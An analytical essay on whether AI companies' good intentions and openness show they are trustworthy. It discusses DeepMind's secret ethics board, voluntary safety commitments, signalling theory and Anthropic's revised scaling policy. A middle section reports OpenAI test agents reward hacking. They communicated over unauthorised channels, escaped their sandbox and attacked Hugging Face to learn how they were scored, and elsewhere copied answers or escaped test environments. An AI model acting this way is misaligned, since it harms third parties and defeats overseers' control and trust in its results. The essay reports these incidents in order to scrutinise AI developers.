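# Good intentions and transparency as tests of trustworthy AI development

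## The argument and its terms

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe themselves as careful and well-meaning, and the founders of several gave safety as a reason for starting them. Critics answer that good intentions do not make the work safe, and that a company gives them reason to doubt it when it won't let others examine what it does. The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

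### The DeepMind ethics board

The sale of DeepMind was an early case that raised most of the issues people still argue about. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the founders set two conditions for a sale: nobody would put the technology to military use, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but would not accept the conditions. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

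The public learned of the board through a leak, which Efrati (2014) reported on the news site The Information on 26 January in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute welcomed the decision as a positive step, although Google had named no members. Others were uneasy, and within two weeks Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board.

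Reporters then spent years asking who sat on the board. In 2015 Amir Mizroch of the Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman, when asked about the secrecy, agreed with the complaint, said he had put the same point to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and promised to make the membership public "in due course". Business Insider's *Google* reported that he refused again that year at a Bloomberg conference, where he also said that DeepMind was building its tools "to empower humanity and not to destroy us". In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the board. He answered that it had convened and was "progressing very well". He said it was an internal body that discussed confidential matters and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members, so there was nothing major to announce. He added that the company might say more later.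 In December 2016 Suleyman was still not naming the members (Nature World News, 2016).

The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* appeared in January 2017, three years after the sale. The newspaper had asked both companies for information several times and received one on-the-record answer, the one from Hassabis. Meanwhile, senior DeepMind staff had cited the board as one of the ways the company was trying to "lead the way" on ethics. A spokesperson now said that outside experts needed a lot of time to learn about AI, but DeepMind declined to comment on the specifics of the board. That October the company launched a research group on ethics and society and promised to publish all of its research, but Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* noted that the older board remained secret.

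It is unclear what the board was. Metz and colleagues put its first meeting on 14 August 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023) describes a "safety council" whose first meeting, also at SpaceX, was its last, and reports that Musk thought it worthless. (Isaacson gives no date, but his order of events suggests a meeting before May 2015.) Hodson's 2019 investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, cites a person familiar with the sale, who described a contract with solid legal force, the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, that gave an Ethics Board control of any future AGI. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on that board. Isaacson and Hodson may be describing different bodies. If Isaacson's account is right, Hassabis was reporting good progress by a board that had already held its last meeting,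 whereas Hodson's account implies that DeepMind had won a stronger safeguard than anyone outside suspected and kept quiet about it.

### The argument in six steps

The general argument that such cases invite runs as follows.

1. A company says that it means well.
2. Sincere intentions leave unintended outcomes possible.
3. Outsiders therefore need evidence of what the company does.
4. The company holds most of that evidence.
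5. A company with sound practices usually has reason to show them.
6. Refusal without a good reason therefore counts against the company.

People who make the argument accept in step 1 that the company is sincere, so they don't have to accuse an executive of lying. DeepMind's founders, for example, gave up a larger payout to get their board, which makes it hard to accuse them of indifference.

The heads of the companies themselves accept step 2. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it while running AI companies shows that they do not think the good intentions of such companies are enough to remove that risk.

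Step 3 also has at least partial support inside the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems. Clark was speaking for his competitors as well as himself, and testing a finished system is narrower than examining how a company works. Campaigners ask for more. In *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy*, Revanur (2024), who founded Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe and equitable AI, refuses to defer to the "judgment or goodwill of CEOs" when the stakes are so high.

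Step 4 follows from how AI is developed. A frontier developer trains a model with large amounts of data and computing power, tests it internally, and then sells access to it. Customers see the product, but the company keeps its training methods, most test results, unreleased models and records of failures private. Employees know more, but their contracts can keep them quiet. According to Revanur, OpenAI's exit papers barred departing staff from criticising the company for life and from revealing that they had agreed to this, and staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI was removing the language. Governments have also had difficulty seeing inside these companies. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* asks how political leaders can develop policy for an industry about which they know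 so little.

Step 5 is an empirical claim about incentives, and its "usually" allows for exceptions. A company that handles risk well can expect credit for showing it from customers, regulators and potential recruits. DeepMind did show it in its health business, where it set up a separate panel to review its work with British hospitals and made the membership public. Suleyman said with some pride that the panellists would be unpaid and free to speak about what they saw. But openness also has drawbacks, as Google found in 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) records that the company announced an outside council on AI on 26 March. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment". An executive who remembered this might keep the next board quiet for reasons unrelated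 to its quality. Hodson's account, if correct, is a more awkward counterexample, because there the company had something creditable to show and withheld it for five years.

Step 6 depends on what one accepts as a good reason. Hassabis cited confidentiality and having nothing to report. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he found the silence defensible. The board dealt with long-term questions, he said, so doing the job well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. These are fair reasons for keeping discussions private and for taking time, but they do not explain why the company withheld the names of people already on the board. In Mizroch's account, Suleyman did not defend withholding them. He said that "fundamentally we remain a corporation".

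### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The six steps support two conclusions, and people who accept one sometimes suppose that they have accepted the other.

The weak conclusion is that outsiders should scrutinise every frontier developer, including those that mean well. It needs only steps 2 and 3. Step 1 clarifies that the rule covers well-meaning developers, and the conclusion would hold even if steps 4 to 6 were false. For example, if the relevant evidence were in public archives, people would still have to read it. The conclusion also implies nothing about any particular company; a reporter who asked for the names of the board in 2014, for example, was not expressing suspicion.

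The strong conclusion is that outsiders should treat a refusal as a warning sign. It rests on steps 4 and 5 and on the proviso about good reasons in step 6. Without step 4, people could consult the evidence directly and would have no need to read anything into a refusal. Step 5 carries most of the weight. Refusal is informative only if companies with poor practices refuse more often than companies with sound ones, or in the notation of probability, if

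P(refusal | poor practices) > P(refusal | sound practices).

The ratio of the first quantity to the second determines how much a refusal should change an observer's view. If the two are equal, the observer learns nothing from a refusal. If the first is only slightly larger, a refusal justifies little more than another question. The strong conclusion does not depend on step 2, because silence could be a bad sign even in a field where results always matched intentions.

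Someone judging DeepMind in 2017 could therefore be confident in the weak conclusion but had much less evidence for the strong one. The comparisons available then counted somewhat against the company. The Guardian mentions Lucid.AI, a small Texan firm with a public six-person ethics board, and DeepMind's own health panel showed that the company could name its overseers when it chose to. But two examples are little evidence of how often serious boards stay secret, and neither body dealt with AGI.

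### Trust, transparency and their kinds

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on a company without checking. Trustworthiness is a property of the company, which must in fact be competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. A perfectly honest company can therefore be untrustworthy because it is incompetent. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Armstrong's welcome for the ethics board in 2014 was a small act of trust, and whether the board deserved it depended on facts he had no way to see.

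Transparency means making information about one's practices, evidence or failures available to others. Disclosure is narrower, meaning a company's own release of information, whether or not anyone has checked it. Verification means someone checking a company's claim without relying on the company's word. Hassabis's 2016 statement to The Guardian was a disclosure that no one outside could verify. Its wording would have made verification difficult in any case, because it is unclear what would make "progressing very well" false. A verifiable claim is precise enough, and backed by enough accessible evidence, for outsiders to find it true or false. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked AI developers to make claims of this kind. Hassabis would have made one if he had said that the board had met three times and listed the people present. A list of names would still have left much about the board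 unknown. One of the two questions in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett) is how different design choices affect a board's ability to reduce risk, and outsiders did not know what choices DeepMind had made for its board.

Transparency also varies with the audience. A company can inform the public, a government, or a vetted evaluator, meaning an outside specialist who sees sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement. The public can compare companies and complain, but it cannot safely be given weapon-building instructions that a model produced during testing. A government can receive them and also has legal powers. An evaluator may have more technical skill than either, but usually depends on the company for access. A company that is open with one audience may not be open with another. In 2024 Revanur cited reports that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which all published a good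 deal about their work, had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their latest models before release, despite having publicly promised to do so.

The other variable is the object, or what the information is about, which can be practices, evidence or incidents. Practices are how a company trains and tests its models and makes decisions, including who oversees those decisions. The DeepMind dispute was about practices. Evidence is the material behind a conclusion about risk, such as the test results that led a company to call a model safe. Publishing evidence late or in too little detail can matter as much as refusing to publish it. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". Incidents are things that went wrong, such as AI agents acting outside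 their developers' limits in 2026, and they are what a company has the least to gain from disclosing voluntarily.

Both variables affect what counts as a refusal in step 6. A developer that withholds the details of a biological-weapons test from the public but gives them to a government institute has answered the request for evidence. A developer that publishes its test results in full but tells nobody about a serious incident has still refused to provide evidence about that incident.

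## Why good intentions do not show that development is safe

Step 2 of the argument, that sincere intentions leave unintended outcomes possible, is easy to accept but of little use without an explanation of how well-meant work goes wrong. Better intentions would remove only some of the causes. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton named five: ignorance, error, immediate interest, basic values and self-defeating prediction. He also warned that unforeseen results are not always unwelcome. All five causes can affect the decisions AI developers face.

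### Merton's five causes

Merton counted as ignorance both what nobody knows and what the person acting has failed to find out, and he noted that people often have to act before they can know enough. A developer is in that position when it decides whether to release a new model. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote there that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources on its own, and that understanding the risks would take further research, but it released the model anyway. Three years later, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine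 human control. If she is right, even a company with excellent motives would have no settled way to measure that risk.

People can make errors when they assess a situation, choose what to do, or carry it out. Merton thought the most common error was assuming that what worked before will work again. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and as of August 2025 no released model had caused a society-wide disaster. Häggström thinks this is mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to challenge the tests. A company that keeps its testing methods because they have worked so far may be making the error Merton described.

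Immediate interest leads people to want one foreseen result so much that they do not consider the others. This can happen when a company decides how fast to build AI. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk because Meta would then be out of position on the most important new technology. Fortune (2025) reported the remark in an article on whether AI was a financial bubble. Both losses he compared were Meta's own. He may well have thought about harm to other people on other occasions, but he did not include it in this comparison.

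Merton's fourth cause, basic values, is uncomfortable for people who found companies on principle, because someone who feels bound by a deep conviction to act may not consider the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, which prized hard work and thrift and so produced wealth, which eroded the austerity it preached. The decision to start another AI laboratory is comparable. In Häggström's summary, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group could defend its choice by its own values, but together they produced a race between four companies, which presumably none of them wanted.

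Merton's idea of self-defeating predictions applies less closely to AI. He observed that a public forecast can make itself false by changing people's behaviour, as when Marx's prediction of growing misery encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent it. An AI developer could cause the same effect by announcing that it expects to stay ahead of its rivals and will use the lead to be careful. Rivals who believe the forecast could work harder and shrink the lead. Forecasts can also bring about what they describe. According to the newsletter Sources, Zuckerberg assumed in an August 2026 essay that once models can improve themselves, every competitive laboratory will have to put substantial computing power into that work or fall behind. An executive who believes this has a reason to commit the computing power, and each one who does makes it more likely that the others will fall behind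 unless they do the same.

Better motives would help most with problems caused by a company's immediate interests, since a company that cared more about outsiders would give more weight to their losses. They would not supply missing knowledge, and they would do little to prevent honest mistakes. When the problem comes from the company's basic values, its sincere belief in them is part of the problem.

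### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Research on trust in organisations shows more exactly what a claim of good intentions leaves out. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier work and found that three characteristics of a trustworthy party kept recurring. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. They point out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* makes a closely similar division between a speaker's intelligence, goodwill and character.

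Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor may know the company well and be very honest, yet feel no attachment to the employee and use a confession of mistakes against them. A mentor who means well but lacks ability may not know who should be told what, and could seriously harm the employee's career. A shortage of any one of the three can therefore undermine trust, although they treat each as a matter of degree.

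When a developer says it puts safety first, it is making a claim about its benevolence. That claim does not establish its ability to contain the model it is testing, or its integrity in keeping to its own rules when a rival releases first. Breaking a promise counts against a company's integrity even if the company still means well. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a company can be among the best in the world at making models more capable and still be poor at controlling them. In 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assessed OpenAI's willingness and ability separately on his blog, thezvi. He called it "excellent" that the company was willing to pause some of its development, and wrote in the same sentence that it was badly failing at ordinary engineering problems.

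For some risks, all developers lack the ability to make development safe. Cotra describes understanding and managing the loss of control over AI as an open scientific problem that no company or research group has solved. On that view, an outsider who picks the most competent developer has still not found one that is competent enough.

Mayer and colleagues built their model for trust between two individuals at work and describe the three characteristics as one person perceives them in another, so applying it to companies stretches it somewhat. Benevolence is especially hard to judge in a company because outsiders can rarely separate it from the profit motive. Platformer noted how many of the policies in Zuckerberg's August essay would help Meta. Faster approval of data centres could help it sell computing power, and looser rules on training data would help it in lawsuits brought by writers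 and artists. Zuckerberg may believe in all of these policies, but readers cannot tell from the essay which of them he would support if they cost Meta money.

### Companies and the people who speak for them

It is even harder to say whose intentions count as a company's. In his December 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that people regularly confuse two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust, the kind people have in a friend, rests on knowing the friend's intentions and expecting the friend to act on them. Social trust is confidence that a stranger or an organisation will behave predictably, and it does not depend on knowing anyone's motives. A person can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it. The parcel arrives either way, but only the post office can deliver parcels for everyone.

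Schneier traces one kind of trust to morals and reputation, which work between people who know one another, and the other to laws and security technologies, which constrain strangers and so work across a whole society. An airline passenger relies on a system that puts trained and rested pilots in cockpits, and doesn't need to know whether the pilot is kind. People confuse the two kinds of trust because they use the same word for both and the same grammar for people and companies. Schneier notices himself doing this when he writes that corporations "like" something. People then mistake the organisation for its spokesperson. He thinks corporations have no morals and behave as badly as the law and concern for their reputation allow.

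That last claim is too strong. DeepMind's founders accepted a lower price to get their conditions, though neither law nor reputation forced them to. The intentions of particular people can therefore shape what a company does, at least for a time. Schneier is more convincing about the mistake itself. When an executive says that the company means well, listeners trust the company as they would trust a person, although the executive may not be able to commit it to anything.

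People with good intentions may leave a company or change their minds. Mustafa Suleyman, who promised in 2015 to make the membership of DeepMind's ethics board public, left Google in 2022. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, was "necessary for a positive AI future", but on a podcast that year he left open the possibility of no longer releasing models that way (Fortune, 2025).

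Investors and employees have their own stakes. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. The directors' formal duty was to humanity, not investors. Investors and most of the staff demanded his return, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Whoever was right about Altman, the directors' intentions did not determine what the company did. Cotra argues that employees and outsiders would both suffer if people lost control of AI, but that employees gain far more from going faster.

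Competition can push a company in a direction that few of its members would choose. Häggström lists four possible reasons why leaders who speak openly about catastrophic risk carry on regardless: they think somebody else will build the technology if they do not, they believe humanity needs their company to get there first, they share a confident culture of "we can handle it", and they face ordinary commercial pressure. He admits that guessing at other people's psychology is fraught. Still, the first three reasons are compatible with caring a great deal about the outcome, and commercial pressure acts on people whatever they care about.

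### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, each working through a long task on its own, and an agent passed by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

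METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

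Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. After studying the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that they broke into another company's systems mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They soon found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Their joint effort to learn how the scorer worked led to the attack.

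That reading has limits, which METR described. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misreported something. The numbers are fairly reliable because METR traced messages back to the agents that wrote them. The account of what the agents in the transcripts were trying to do is an interpretation, though it is better supported than the early reports.

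All of this could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting it. The company was trying to find out how dangerous its models were, and a score an agent gets by cheating is useless for that. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. ExploitGym's builders did not intend to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that between 30% and 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

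Training taught OpenAI's agents behavior that nobody had planned. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains the incident as a case of reward hacking. Developers train many models by trial and error, rewarding success, and a model sometimes learns to get the reward in a way its trainers never intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this in its own records. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task. The trainers wanted to reward persistence and competence, but their scoring also rewarded cheating.

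Ignorance explains only part of this. As the title of the Axios article indicates, OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Several of its researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised, unauthorised message boards since at least May. Merton's second cause, error, better explains the company's conduct by July, because it had evidence of how the models behaved and relied on controls that did not hold. It is reasonable to blame OpenAI for that without supposing that anyone wished Hugging Face harm.

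The incident also does not seem to reflect anything peculiar to OpenAI's motives. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. The Standard (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in September that the industry had not yet solved key problems of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. If companies with different founders and different stated aims all have such incidents, knowing a company's aims does little to help predict whether it will have one.

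### What good intentions can still predict

Intentions may be a better guide to what a company does after a surprise. A developer that cares about harm to others will probably look harder for the cause and give up more to prevent another. OpenAI's conduct after the break-in somewhat supports this. In its first statement, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity". It let METR's team in for two days, then invited them back twice when they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

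But a company with worse motives might have done much the same, because OpenAI was also under outside pressure. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it and other states were asking questions. Its record on smaller incidents was also less impressive. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said this was not a security incident.

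A company's intentions are worth knowing, and the best evidence of them is how it responded to earlier surprises, particularly when behaving well required sacrifices. But knowing its intentions doesn't make the first surprise any less likely. It also offers little reassurance about the risk that worries Häggström most, an accident so large that the company has no chance to respond well.

Another reply is that motives matter more than procedures, because a badly motivated company can game any check that outsiders devise. A company determined to mislead its investigators could have exploited several features of METR's investigation. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, attested that they were unredacted, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also said it worried that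 the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

The reply shows that good will and honesty are still necessary, and that an audit is worth less when the audited company wants to defeat it, but it doesn't show that checks are useless. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can tell a thorough investigation from an overly friendly one. That would make audits harder, if not impossible, to game. A company that could fake its way through an audit could also issue an insincere statement of good intentions, so the reply gives no reason to accept such a statement in place of an audit.

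### Zuckerberg's argument from incentives

Zuckerberg offered a reply that does not depend on any assumption about motives. On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow down together, he wrote that every laboratory already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. As Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he argued that users will not want agents that depart from their instructions, so companies will compete on trust and alignment. He added that companies face liability if their systems cause harm. As evidence, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

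In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is an argument for cooperation without trust. They point out that people can safely deal with someone they don't trust if that person's own motives will lead them to act as others wish, or if they face outside punishment for acting otherwise. The argument is therefore a more serious reply than an appeal to good character, and the Muse delay is some evidence for it. Zuckerberg called the delay "the right thing for people and for us". If he was right, the public's interest and Meta's coincided, so the delay does not show what Meta would do when they conflict.

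The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case for the argument about customers. Most of the agents came from a model that OpenAI was not selling, and the victim was another company, so no dissatisfied user could have switched to another developer. Customers can punish a developer when they see its products misbehave, but they have much less influence over what happens inside its laboratories.

Companies can be held liable for harm to outsiders, but usually only after the harm is done. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, notes that weeks before the post Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by American states, which alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. If the allegations were true, even the prospect of paying that much did not prevent the harm, and no company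 could pay for a catastrophe of the kind Häggström describes.

Competition also rewards speed. Zuckerberg himself assumed in his essay that laboratories which neglect self-improving AI will fall behind. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The incident shows that the incentive to be careful was not enough to make Meta's development safe that summer, though it does not refute a claim about incentives, because they may work by making companies more careful after a failure.

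Zuckerberg establishes that a developer can have selfish reasons to be careful, and that outsiders may sometimes rely on those reasons more than on its declarations. Outsiders would still have to find out how strong the reasons are at a given company and whether its engineers can act on them. Zuckerberg does not seem to disagree, since in the same post he called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said that there should be more of them.

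## What a company's promise is worth as evidence

Careless companies can say they put safety first as easily as careful ones can, so the statement does little to help outsiders tell them apart. Promises about specific conduct should help more, and AI developers have made many since 2023. Economists worked out decades ago when an interested party's word is informative, and their results apply fairly directly to these promises.

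### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something a receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. If they want exactly the same decision, the sender has no reason to mislead. The further their interests diverge, the less the sender can convey, and beyond a certain point the receiver does best to ignore the message.

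A version of their numerical example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public thinks every value equally likely. The public wants to trust the model exactly as much as it deserves, the company wants 0.1 more trust than that, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The public cannot believe exact figures, because the company would inflate them. The company can still credibly say "low" when the true value is under 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public responds to each word with the average for its range, 0.15 or 0.65. At 0.3, the company wants trust of 0.4, which is midway between those responses. Below 0.3, the response to "low" is closer to what it wants, and above 0.3, the response to "high" is closer, so it has no reason to lie. But a company at 0.35 and a company at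 0.95 both say "high", and once the company wants at least 0.25 more trust than it deserves, nothing it says is informative. The same is true of a developer that always gains from more trust, however unsafe its model.

Actions can be more informative than words. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. Some workers produce 1 and others 2, and a unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers gain by studying, because they end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 instead of 1. The others would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they take the lower wage. Education then sorts the workers even if it teaches them nothing, because it costs one group more than the other.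 An expensive gesture that costs every company the same, such as a large donation to safety research, does not sort companies in this way and may mainly show that the donor is rich.

Accepting a searching audit is more like Spence's education. It takes up staff time at any company, but a careless company also risks exposure.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe real companies. An observer starts out thinking it 50% likely that a company is careful. If 99% of careful companies and 95% of careless ones profess good intentions, then after hearing the profession the observer should think

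P(careful | profession) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

If 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones accept a searching audit, then

P(careful | acceptance) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80.

Professing good intentions raises the observer's estimate by one percentage point, while accepting the audit raises it by thirty, before the auditors have found anything. Repeating the profession adds almost nothing, because a company that said it once would say it again. Nearly every company makes the profession because the observer's estimate for one that declined to would fall to about 17%. The thirty-point increase depends on the audit being rigorous. If the audit were so lax that 75% of careless companies would accept it, acceptance would raise the estimate only to about 52%.

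### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, publishing safety reports, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Voonze's *OpenAI, Google and other companies sign White House pledge over AI risks* reports that the companies accepted no specific deadlines, though President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, said that breaking a public commitment could count as a deceptive practice. The companies therefore risked a penalty,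 but the broad wording of the commitments would have made them difficult to enforce.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and gave a point only where the company's own public documents showed it had met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the end of 2024. All 16 companies had made essentially the same promise, so an observer could not have used it to predict which companies would score high and which low.

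Protecting model weights was the weakest area. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores they describe cannot produce it.)

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports. A company could have excellent security for its weights and keep quiet about it to avoid helping attackers. Still, at least one company met each security indicator based on its public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

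High scores need equal caution. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing AI-generated sound and images, partly because many of them made no models that generate either and so had nothing to do. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have wanted to do anyway to sell them. The scores therefore cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September about 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

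Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on only about 76%. They name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies published. If two researchers using the same rubric disagree on about a quarter of the cases, a company accused of breaking such a commitment can usually argue that it kept it.

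Google and OpenAI had both promised to publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. In 2025, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and it was harder to judge whether that broke the promise. Some people argued that the commitment did not specifically require a company to release the report and the model together. On that reading Google had kept its promise, although for weeks outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for safety at all.

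### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had made its own promise, which seemed to require a much greater sacrifice. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

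Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

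Anthropic also argued that the old policy had given it a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The new policy still set some conditions. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards and to delay development in two situations. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is if all competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July. The number of revisions alone is not evidence that the policy has weakened,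 but frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to track what the company has promised.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and that many now expected Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would much interfere with its business. They also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

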